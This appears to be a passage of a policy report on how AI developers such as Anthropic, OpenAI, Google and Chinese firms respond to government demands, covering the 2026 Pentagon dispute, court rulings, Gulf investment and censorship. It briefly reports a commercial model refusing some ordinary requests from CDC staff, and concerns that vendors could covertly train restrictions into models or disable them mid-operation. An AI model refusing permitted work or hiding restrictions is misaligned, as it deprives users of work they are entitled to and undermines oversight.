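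Google's staff and ethics reviewers still have some influence. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports, citing records seen by Bloomberg, that an internal ethics review took place before the withdrawal. Google may now be willing to sell the military a general model but not to build a weapon, which is a narrower limit than its 2018 pledge.

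A few senior researchers may have more power over a firm than a petition with a thousand signatures. Alex Turner (TurnTrout), a DeepMind scientist who left over Google's agreement with the Pentagon, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he organized a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose it. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to quit. Dean apparently made no such threat, so nobody can check this. He left Google later that summer, but Turner says no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

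Others have also resigned, including Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who left in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

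## How frontier AI developers have answered governments so far

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". Google and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, both faced this demand. Google's executives signed a military contract that many of their staff opposed, while Anthropic's chief executive turned the Pentagon down. Governments rarely make the same demand of several developers at once, so the episode is an unusually good test of how these firms respond, even though only one of them refused.

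Developers have also dealt with Gulf monarchies and with China, and between them they have used all five responses.

| Developer | Government | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Relaxed its usage rules for defense and intelligence work | Cooperation |
| Anthropic | United States | Rejected the "all lawful uses" term, February 2026 | Refusal |
| OpenAI, xAI, Google | United States | Accepted lawful-use terms, some with limits attached | Cooperation |
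| OpenAI | United Arab Emirates | Discussed a local ChatGPT with the Abu Dhabi company G42 | Hedging |
| Anthropic | Qatar and the UAE | Sought investment but not local data centers | Hedging |
| Anthropic | China | Stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Exit |
| Chinese developers | China | Train and filter models to meet content rules | Cooperation and preemptive compliance |

### What the Pentagon demanded

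American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Amodei (2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for these customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets with no human involved.

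According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see what the military typed into Claude. For two years the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

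That fall the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, exchanged draft wording by email from December to March.

Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a profile of anyone. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought today's models made too many mistakes. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered to work on them with the Pentagon.

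The two sides also clashed over a real operation. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's part in it. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software during a mission. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude in the operation.

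On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

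Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied it was essential. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

### The designation and its cost

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered work unrelated to defense.

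Officials wrote up their reasons afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Several federal agencies stopped using Claude within days, some within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the possible consequences of staying. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

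Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit, and nobody learned whether it was right because Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26. In November, investors were not deterred from buying shares in what the Associated Press described as the largest initial public offering on record. But the court had already stopped the broadest measures, so the sale doesn't show that refusing would have cost Anthropic little without a court's help.

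### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not vendors, should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no comparable power over the head of an AI company. The argument doesn't depend on trusting this administration, because a supplier with different politics could just as easily forbid the use of its software to defend an ally.

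Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, puts it well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about who had the authority to rule them out.

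The government had a practical worry too. Michael stated in a court declaration that in December Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Roger Parloff, who covered a July hearing in the California case for Lawfare, reported that the government also feared Anthropic might train restrictions into later versions of Claude without disclosing them.

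There was some basis for this. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. But an army that has the same problem during a battle may not have time to wait for a fix.

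All this is a strong argument for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help it do and Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a much weaker argument for telling the Treasury Department to stop using Claude, or for forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude in its own payroll office.

### Why Anthropic won one case and lost the other

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges to designations under one of them, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. Neither is an appeal from the other, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

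| | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| What Anthropic challenged | That designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
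| Result | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She first asked whether the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became hostile "through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not done so.

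Her best evidence is that officials did not behave as though they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military. Michael kept negotiating after calling the company an unacceptable threat. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

The official explanation also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the only thing that set Anthropic apart was that officials no longer trusted it.

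Lin accepted only some of Anthropic's arguments. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

The appeals court applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

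Katsas left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks. He warned that restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also excused the Pentagon for not notifying Anthropic earlier, because the company later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

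The two courts' free-speech rulings seem to conflict because they looked at different speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. That is plausible, since Anthropic had supported regulation for years without being punished. Lin focused more narrowly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute, and on that point the government's own documents are hard to explain away.

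Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by Republican president George H. W. Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. She also considered the position of Anthropic's replacement, which would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

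Henderson's view of how far the law reaches seems stronger than the majority's. Every developer trains its own models and could put hidden restrictions in them, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate any developer. But the words "any person" support the majority, and judges are usually reluctant to overrule the military on security.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic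 PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

Which court was right about the speech matters little for this report, because selective punishment covers what a firm refused as well as what it said, and the appeals court agreed that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused. The government's defenders could fairly call dropping a difficult supplier from the Pentagon's own systems an ordinary purchasing decision, but that does not explain Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that no law allowed the order, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether one did.

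### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had other vendors to choose from. By late February the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI and was close to one with Google, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, citing The New York Times. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. That spring the Pentagon made similar agreements with other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

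OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but published its own limits, which barred its models from carrying out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions about people. The company said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. Sam Altman, its chief executive, soon admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days the company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

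In a message to staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. But much of OpenAI's wording does refer to existing law, and Amodei's complaint was that existing law permits too much surveillance.

In one respect, OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic ever had, because it operates filters that can block a request, while Anthropic could not check whether its bans were followed. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a vendor might interrupt a military task, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. It did not, which further supports Lin's view that Anthropic's public defiance mattered a good deal.

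Google's agreement allowed Gemini to be used for any lawful government purpose. According to press accounts, one clause says that Gemini should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but another denies Google any right to veto lawful military decisions. The first clause is therefore closer to a statement of intent than to a restriction.

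All three companies cooperated, and OpenAI came closest to hedging, since it kept some technical control. This is roughly what the profit view predicts. The fear view fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic refused after an explicit threat and still did not accept the Pentagon's terms after its rivals had. Hayes's account suggests that a developer would weaken at that point, as the chairman of the Hutschenreuther porcelain company did. But nine months is a short time. Michael's email also suggests that the two sides nearly reached a compromise in March, so Anthropic held firm on the two bans but was still willing to make a deal.

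Anthropic also fits the idea that firms do better if they prepare, because it wrote its limits into contracts before anyone objected to them. But the effect of preparing is hard to separate from the effect of its founders' convictions, which presumably led it to write those limits.

### How staff and customers reacted

Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the designation would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal.

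TechNet and three other technology trade associations also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and Thayer's institute says its own brief was the only one there on the government's side. Anthropic received more support than the largest law firms gave Perkins Coie in 2025. Giving that support was less risky, because an association's brief does not expose any one member. The associations also had a stake in the case, since their members feared the same treatment without warning.

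Consumers reacted within a day. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store that weekend, and the research firm Sensor Tower recorded a jump in people deleting ChatGPT. These figures show that a refusal can attract customers as well as drive them away, but they reflect only a few days of anger. Extra app users also matter less to Anthropic than they would to OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Business customers, who had government contracts of their own to protect, mostly reacted with alarm.

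### Gulf money and a ChatGPT for the Emirates

Anthropic has been less strict about authoritarian investors than about military uses. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi investment, citing national security. But in July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

His reason was that the region had perhaps $100 billion to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the returns would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also expected people to call the company hypocritical.

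Amodei distinguished between taking money from the Gulf and building large data centers there, which he thought would give authoritarian governments a dangerous technology. He recognized that Anthropic might not be able to keep the two separate, because investors who may fund the next round gain some influence. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions, and to refuse if the investors made further demands. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in September 2025, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped lead a larger round in February 2026.

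No Gulf government is known to have demanded anything in return, so this is accommodation only in a weak sense. It is best described as hedging, because Anthropic accepted part of the relationship and held back the part that would be hardest to undo. Jones and Lubinski's history of Beiersdorf is a reason for caution, since the company's partners were friendly until they had something they wanted to keep.

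OpenAI went further in May 2025, when it announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi with G42, an AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. MGX has also invested in OpenAI.

In early 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, adapted to the country's dialect, politics and limits on speech. The report described talks rather than a finished product, so it is evidence that OpenAI was willing to consider such a version, but much weaker evidence of what the company would agree to.

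A separate local product lets a company satisfy one government without changing what everyone else sees. Emirati law punishes criticism of the country's rulers, so a compliant chatbot would have to avoid some subjects or repeat the official line on them. Google's censored search engine in China is the obvious precedent. OpenAI's policy on localized versions calls for telling users when it has left something out to comply with the law, as Google did in 2006. That kind of notice works for a missing search result, but less well for a chatbot that answers every question with a slight political slant, because nothing is visibly missing.

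### Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not operate. It argued that Chinese law could force Chinese-owned companies to share data or help the intelligence services. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

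This counts as exit because Anthropic left a line of business, but it is an unusual case, since Beijing had not asked the company for anything and the decision pleased Washington. Amodei cited it in his February statement as proof that Anthropic had defended American interests at its own expense. The decision is therefore poor evidence that the company would give up as much to resist its home government. It probably reduced Anthropic's exposure to later Chinese demands, since Beijing now has fewer Anthropic customers to pressure.

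### Chinese developers

Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have much less choice. The 2023 rules that require "core socialist values" also make any service that could influence public opinion pass a security assessment and register with the regulator.

A technical standard from February 2024 gives some of the details. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including attempts to undermine state power. It must also prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit restricts how cautious a company can be, because a model that refuses every question about politics will fail.

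The standard makes the rules only slightly less vague. Officials publish the categories and pass marks but leave companies to write the questions, so a developer still has to guess what a regulator will object to. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models themselves, by asking large batches of questions to models at companies including ByteDance and Alibaba.

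A developer cooperates by meeting the tests, and anything it censors beyond them is preemptive compliance. Some of that extra censorship reaches users abroad. In January 2025 Wired examined R1, a model that DeepSeek lets anyone download. DeepSeek's own app deleted sensitive answers while the model was still writing them. Copies running on other companies' computers were less restricted but still steered some answers toward the official line.

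The 2023 rules cover services for the public in China, so they do not obviously require censorship elsewhere. The reason for it may be that training one model for every market is cheaper than training two, rather than fear or a wish to please officials. Apple's engraving filter in Taiwan had a similarly mundane explanation. Foreign users can retrain a downloadable model, and the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 with much of the censorship removed.

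Chinese developers have not openly refused the content rules, and they can't easily leave. Their engineers, computers and most of their customers are in China, and the government controls the export of important technologies. Manus, which makes an AI agent, tried to leave in 2025 by moving its headquarters to Singapore. In December Meta agreed to buy it, and within weeks China's commerce ministry announced that it would review whether the sale complied with Chinese law. A company that trains a leading model in China would probably find leaving harder than Manus did, because Manus built its agent on other companies' models and had moved most of its business abroad before the sale.

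## How AI developers' bargaining position compares with that of earlier firms

A firm's bargaining power depends on how much the government would lose if the firm refused a request, compared with how much the firm would lose. IG Farben could turn down the rayon request because the regime had no other firm that could do IG Farben's work. Degussa, by contrast, waited three years for permits to build plants it badly wanted. The leading AI developers resemble IG Farben in some respects and Degussa in others.

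Much of the current evidence concerns Anthropic, which published its finances and political risks in October 2026 as a condition of offering shares to the public.

| Factor | Earlier firms | Leading AI developers, late 2026 | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute suppliers | Hutschenreuther's rival became an alternative within about a year | The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months | Government |
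| Sales to government | Rearmament drove much of IG Farben's and Degussa's expansion | Around 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue | Developer |
| Official permission | Nazi officials rationed steel, labor and building permits | Officials control export rules, power and visas | Government |
| Fixed assets | Mines and factories could not move | Data centers can't move, but model weights and staff can | Developer abroad, government at home |
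| Customers | Law firms' corporate clients feared officials | Many business customers do too, but some buyers may welcome a refusal | Mixed |
| Owners | General Motors gave ground to keep Opel | Anthropic's founders and a trust outvote its public shareholders | Developer |

### How fast a government can switch

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the best available measure of how quickly a government can change suppliers. By mid-June 2026, less than four months after the break, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on its general AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A Korean report citing the BBC puts the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude in early October (정, 2026, *美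 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The department had aimed for the end of August but missed the date because so many of its systems contained Claude.

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, notes in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* (June 2026) that the military was still using Claude to choose targets in Iran a week after banning it. Anthropic had something the Pentagon could not do without, but only for a few months. The Nazi regime had to promote five fiber companies to get around IG Farben, whereas the Pentagon could choose among several finished products.

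If every leading American developer refused to work with a government, that government could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. American hosting companies already offer one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on computers in the United States, according to *Anthropic*, published by the investment research site Sacra. The Pentagon is unlikely to use a Chinese model for classified work, but a smaller government might accept one, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model it has released.

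### Government money and government permission

Anthropic earns very little of its money from governments. In March, its executives told a court that they expected more than half a billion dollars in public sector revenue in 2026, including over $150 million from the Pentagon, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. The company earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, so even the full-year forecast of half a billion would be about 1.5% of that. The executives made the forecast before most of the year's growth, but it is unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

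Anthropic depends far more on official permission than earlier firms did. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Presumably the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The department later lifted the restrictions.

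It is unclear whether the order was selective punishment. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities and told the White House, so officials had a security reason to act. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that rival models could find the same ones, and dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting that view. Whatever the motive, a single order took the company's best products off the market, which losing government contracts could not have done.

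*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists other ways a state can put pressure on AI companies, such as cutting them off from the electricity grid, restricting their chip supply or bringing antitrust cases. Control over electricity is probably the most useful of these to a government. The paper cites a forecast that data centers will more than double their electricity use by 2030. A delayed grid connection is also hard to attribute to politics, as a Turkish tax audit is. Chip export licenses matter mainly to developers building abroad, who then need approval from both their home government and the host.

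Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

### What a developer can move

Few valuable assets are as easy to move as a trained model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on a portable hard drive at one byte each. But a developer needs enormous data centers to serve a model to millions of people, and those can't be moved.

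Unlike Vernon's mining company, which was tied to a mine, Anthropic is tied mostly to payments it has agreed to make. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within a year. Anthropic has about $147 billion in cash and credit, roughly twice that amount, but it must also cover wages and other costs.

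The contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, while many of its customers pay only for what they use and can leave at any time. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) also describes a computing deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk also controls xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. A government that could not legally stop Anthropic might find it easier to influence one of Anthropic's suppliers.

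The ability to move its model weights and staff gives an AI developer much more leverage over a host government than over its home government, which can forbid it to export the weights. Hirschman's point that capital owners in the largest countries have nowhere else to go also applies to AI developers, because few other places have enough computing power. Individual researchers can leave more easily, but many have nowhere comparable to work outside the United States and China.

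### Customers who may punish either choice

A government can put pressure on an AI developer through customers it would never consider sanctioning. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, one financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract with the company, and another paused a $15 million one. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions also ran into trouble. Figma, a design software company that built AI features on Claude, told its investors that the dispute could hurt its sales to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

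Other customers may prefer a developer that refuses. In remarks reposted on longform.social, Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, suggested that the dispute might reassure buyers outside the United States. That seems plausible for European firms worried about American surveillance, but so far there is much better evidence that Anthropic nearly lost customers than that it gained foreign ones.

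Anthropic's sales are also more concentrated than one would expect from its number of customers. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies invest in Anthropic, supply it, compete with it and have government contracts. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, arguing that the ban would impose urgent costs on contractors, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. But Amazon's reported trip to the White House shows that a partner may also help the government.

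So far the dispute has not visibly stopped Anthropic's growth. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion in the third quarter. Growth then slowed and Anthropic returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but the company blamed expensive short-term computing and a donation program. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the dispute, or how badly it would have done if Judge Lin had not blocked the broader bans.

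### Owners who can't vote for a settlement

Public shareholders usually make a firm more cautious, because they can replace directors who lose them money. Anthropic's shareholders can't easily do that. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

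These rules protect Anthropic from a shareholder vote, but not from a falling share price. The company will probably need to raise more money to pay for computing, and employees who own shares will notice if a political fight lowers the value of those shares. But Anthropic has warned investors about political retaliation, which makes it harder for them to complain later that it misled them.

Sovereign wealth funds differ from ordinary shareholders because the governments behind them may want something besides profit. Anthropic's investors include Singapore's GIC and Temasek as well as the Qatari and Abu Dhabi funds. None of them can outvote the founders, so they would have influence mainly if the company needed their money again.

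### Why rivalry may make restraint unstable

Gregory argues that competition pushes AI developers to abandon their limits even if they would all prefer to keep them. He compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep their limits on military use. With invented numbers, the first developer's gains might look like this:

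| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its limits | 6 | 0 |
| Developer drops its limits | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gets 4 more points by dropping its limits. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their limits and get 4 points each, although they would have got 6 each if both had kept them.

Gregory's main point is that the government maintains the dilemma AI developers face by rewarding those that comply and punishing those that don't, whereas nobody designs such a dilemma in an ordinary market. In his view, Palantir escaped it by "defecting first", meaning that it built its business around government surveillance and military work before anyone forced it to choose.

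The argument's weakness is that its conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs. Suppose keeping its limits also brought a developer customers and staff worth five points. Keeping them would then earn it 11 points rather than 10 if its rival kept the limits, and 5 rather than 4 if its rival dropped them, so it would do better to keep them in either case. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, about a day of its third-quarter sales. The contract alone was therefore a weak reason to give in, and the threatened punishment was a much stronger one.

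Developers also face each other repeatedly, unlike the prisoners, and players in repeated games can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing those who defect. Sustaining cooperation would be hard here because there are more than two developers and the government needs only one of them. The American law firms also dealt with each other every day, and that did not help them hold out together.

Gregory is therefore probably right that developers will rarely refuse together, but wrong to treat giving in as the only rational choice, since Anthropic refused and its business survived. Gregory also points out that Anthropic scrapped binding commitments in its main safety policy during the dispute, but the timing alone doesn't show that government pressure was the reason.

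### Why scarcity may give developers unusual power

The opposing argument is that few companies can train a leading model, which gives them leverage over governments. Singh and Reuel write that such companies can resist a state by refusing to share data, threatening to move, lobbying for favorable rules, or keeping their models' workings secret so that regulators can't check them. The Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude supports this argument, as does other federal agencies' reported use of Anthropic's Mythos while the government was calling the company a risk.

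Scarcity helps the leading developers as a group much more than it helps any one of them. If three or four companies make adequate models, losing one would disrupt a government for a few months, but losing all of them would be a serious problem. A single developer would have IG Farben's kind of power only if its model stayed far ahead of the rest for a long time, and the government would then also have a stronger reason to compel it to cooperate. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) lists possible nationalization among the risks Anthropic described to investors.

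Developers may also prefer to use their power to get closer to the government. Alpert (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, contrasts Apple's refusal a decade ago to help the FBI get into users' phones with technology executives' current praise of President Trump. He thinks they are betting that closeness will be profitable both now and after Trump leaves office. Alpert worked in the Biden administration and is not a neutral observer, but the bet on profits after Trump does look risky. The Hungarian firms closest to Orbán did very well for years and are now losing contracts.

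### Accommodation that users can't see

AI developers can change what they tell the public more cheaply and less visibly than earlier firms could. After training a model on a vast amount of text, a company puts it through post-training, which rewards some kinds of answers and discourages others. In some methods, the company writes a list of principles, the model criticizes and revises its own answers to fit them, and the revised answers become training material. Rewriting one principle, such as one on how to discuss a country's leader, could change the answers every user gets.

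In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare the ways of doing this:

- Filtering the original training text goes deepest, but it means training the model again at enormous cost.
- Post-training needs moderate to high computing power and expertise, much less than starting over, and its effects persist until someone trains them away.
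- Changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. Users can get around it more easily.

Even post-training costs little for a company that already has a leading model, though changes to a model's behavior are not necessarily precise. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from xAI's Grok, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because of new system prompts. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler. No government is known to have asked for that change, but the method would work the same way if one did.

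People noticed what had happened to Grok because the results were so extreme. A careful change would be much harder to find. Citizen Lab could extract Apple's engraving rules and count them, but post-training leaves no list of banned words, only small adjustments to billions of numbers. Outsiders would have to ask the old and new versions the same question many times. They would need about 400 answers per question from each version to reliably detect that a model now criticizes a policy in 50% of its answers instead of 60%. They would also need to have tested the old version before the company withdrew it.

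Even then they could not easily tell why the answers had changed, because developers constantly update models for ordinary reasons. Western models also produce somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese even when nobody at the company has decided to censor them, because so much of their Chinese training text had already passed through censors.

Ball and Hackemann worry that developers will apply the strictest government's rules to all users to avoid the cost of separate versions. Their own comparison suggests this may not happen, because using a different system prompt for each country costs almost nothing. However, a strict regulator might not accept such a shallow change, and DeepSeek's downloadable model did retain some Chinese censorship when used abroad.

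Preemptive compliance is unusually tempting for AI developers. If a developer quietly adjusts its model to please officials, a judge has no order to review, and American law may well protect the adjustment as the company's own speech.

### Objections to the comparison

The most important difference between IG Farben and American AI developers is that IG Farben faced a dictatorship, while American companies can challenge the government in court. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic within a month, which no German firm could have hoped for after 1933. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how severely a government will punish refusal, and American developers should refuse more often than German industrialists did.

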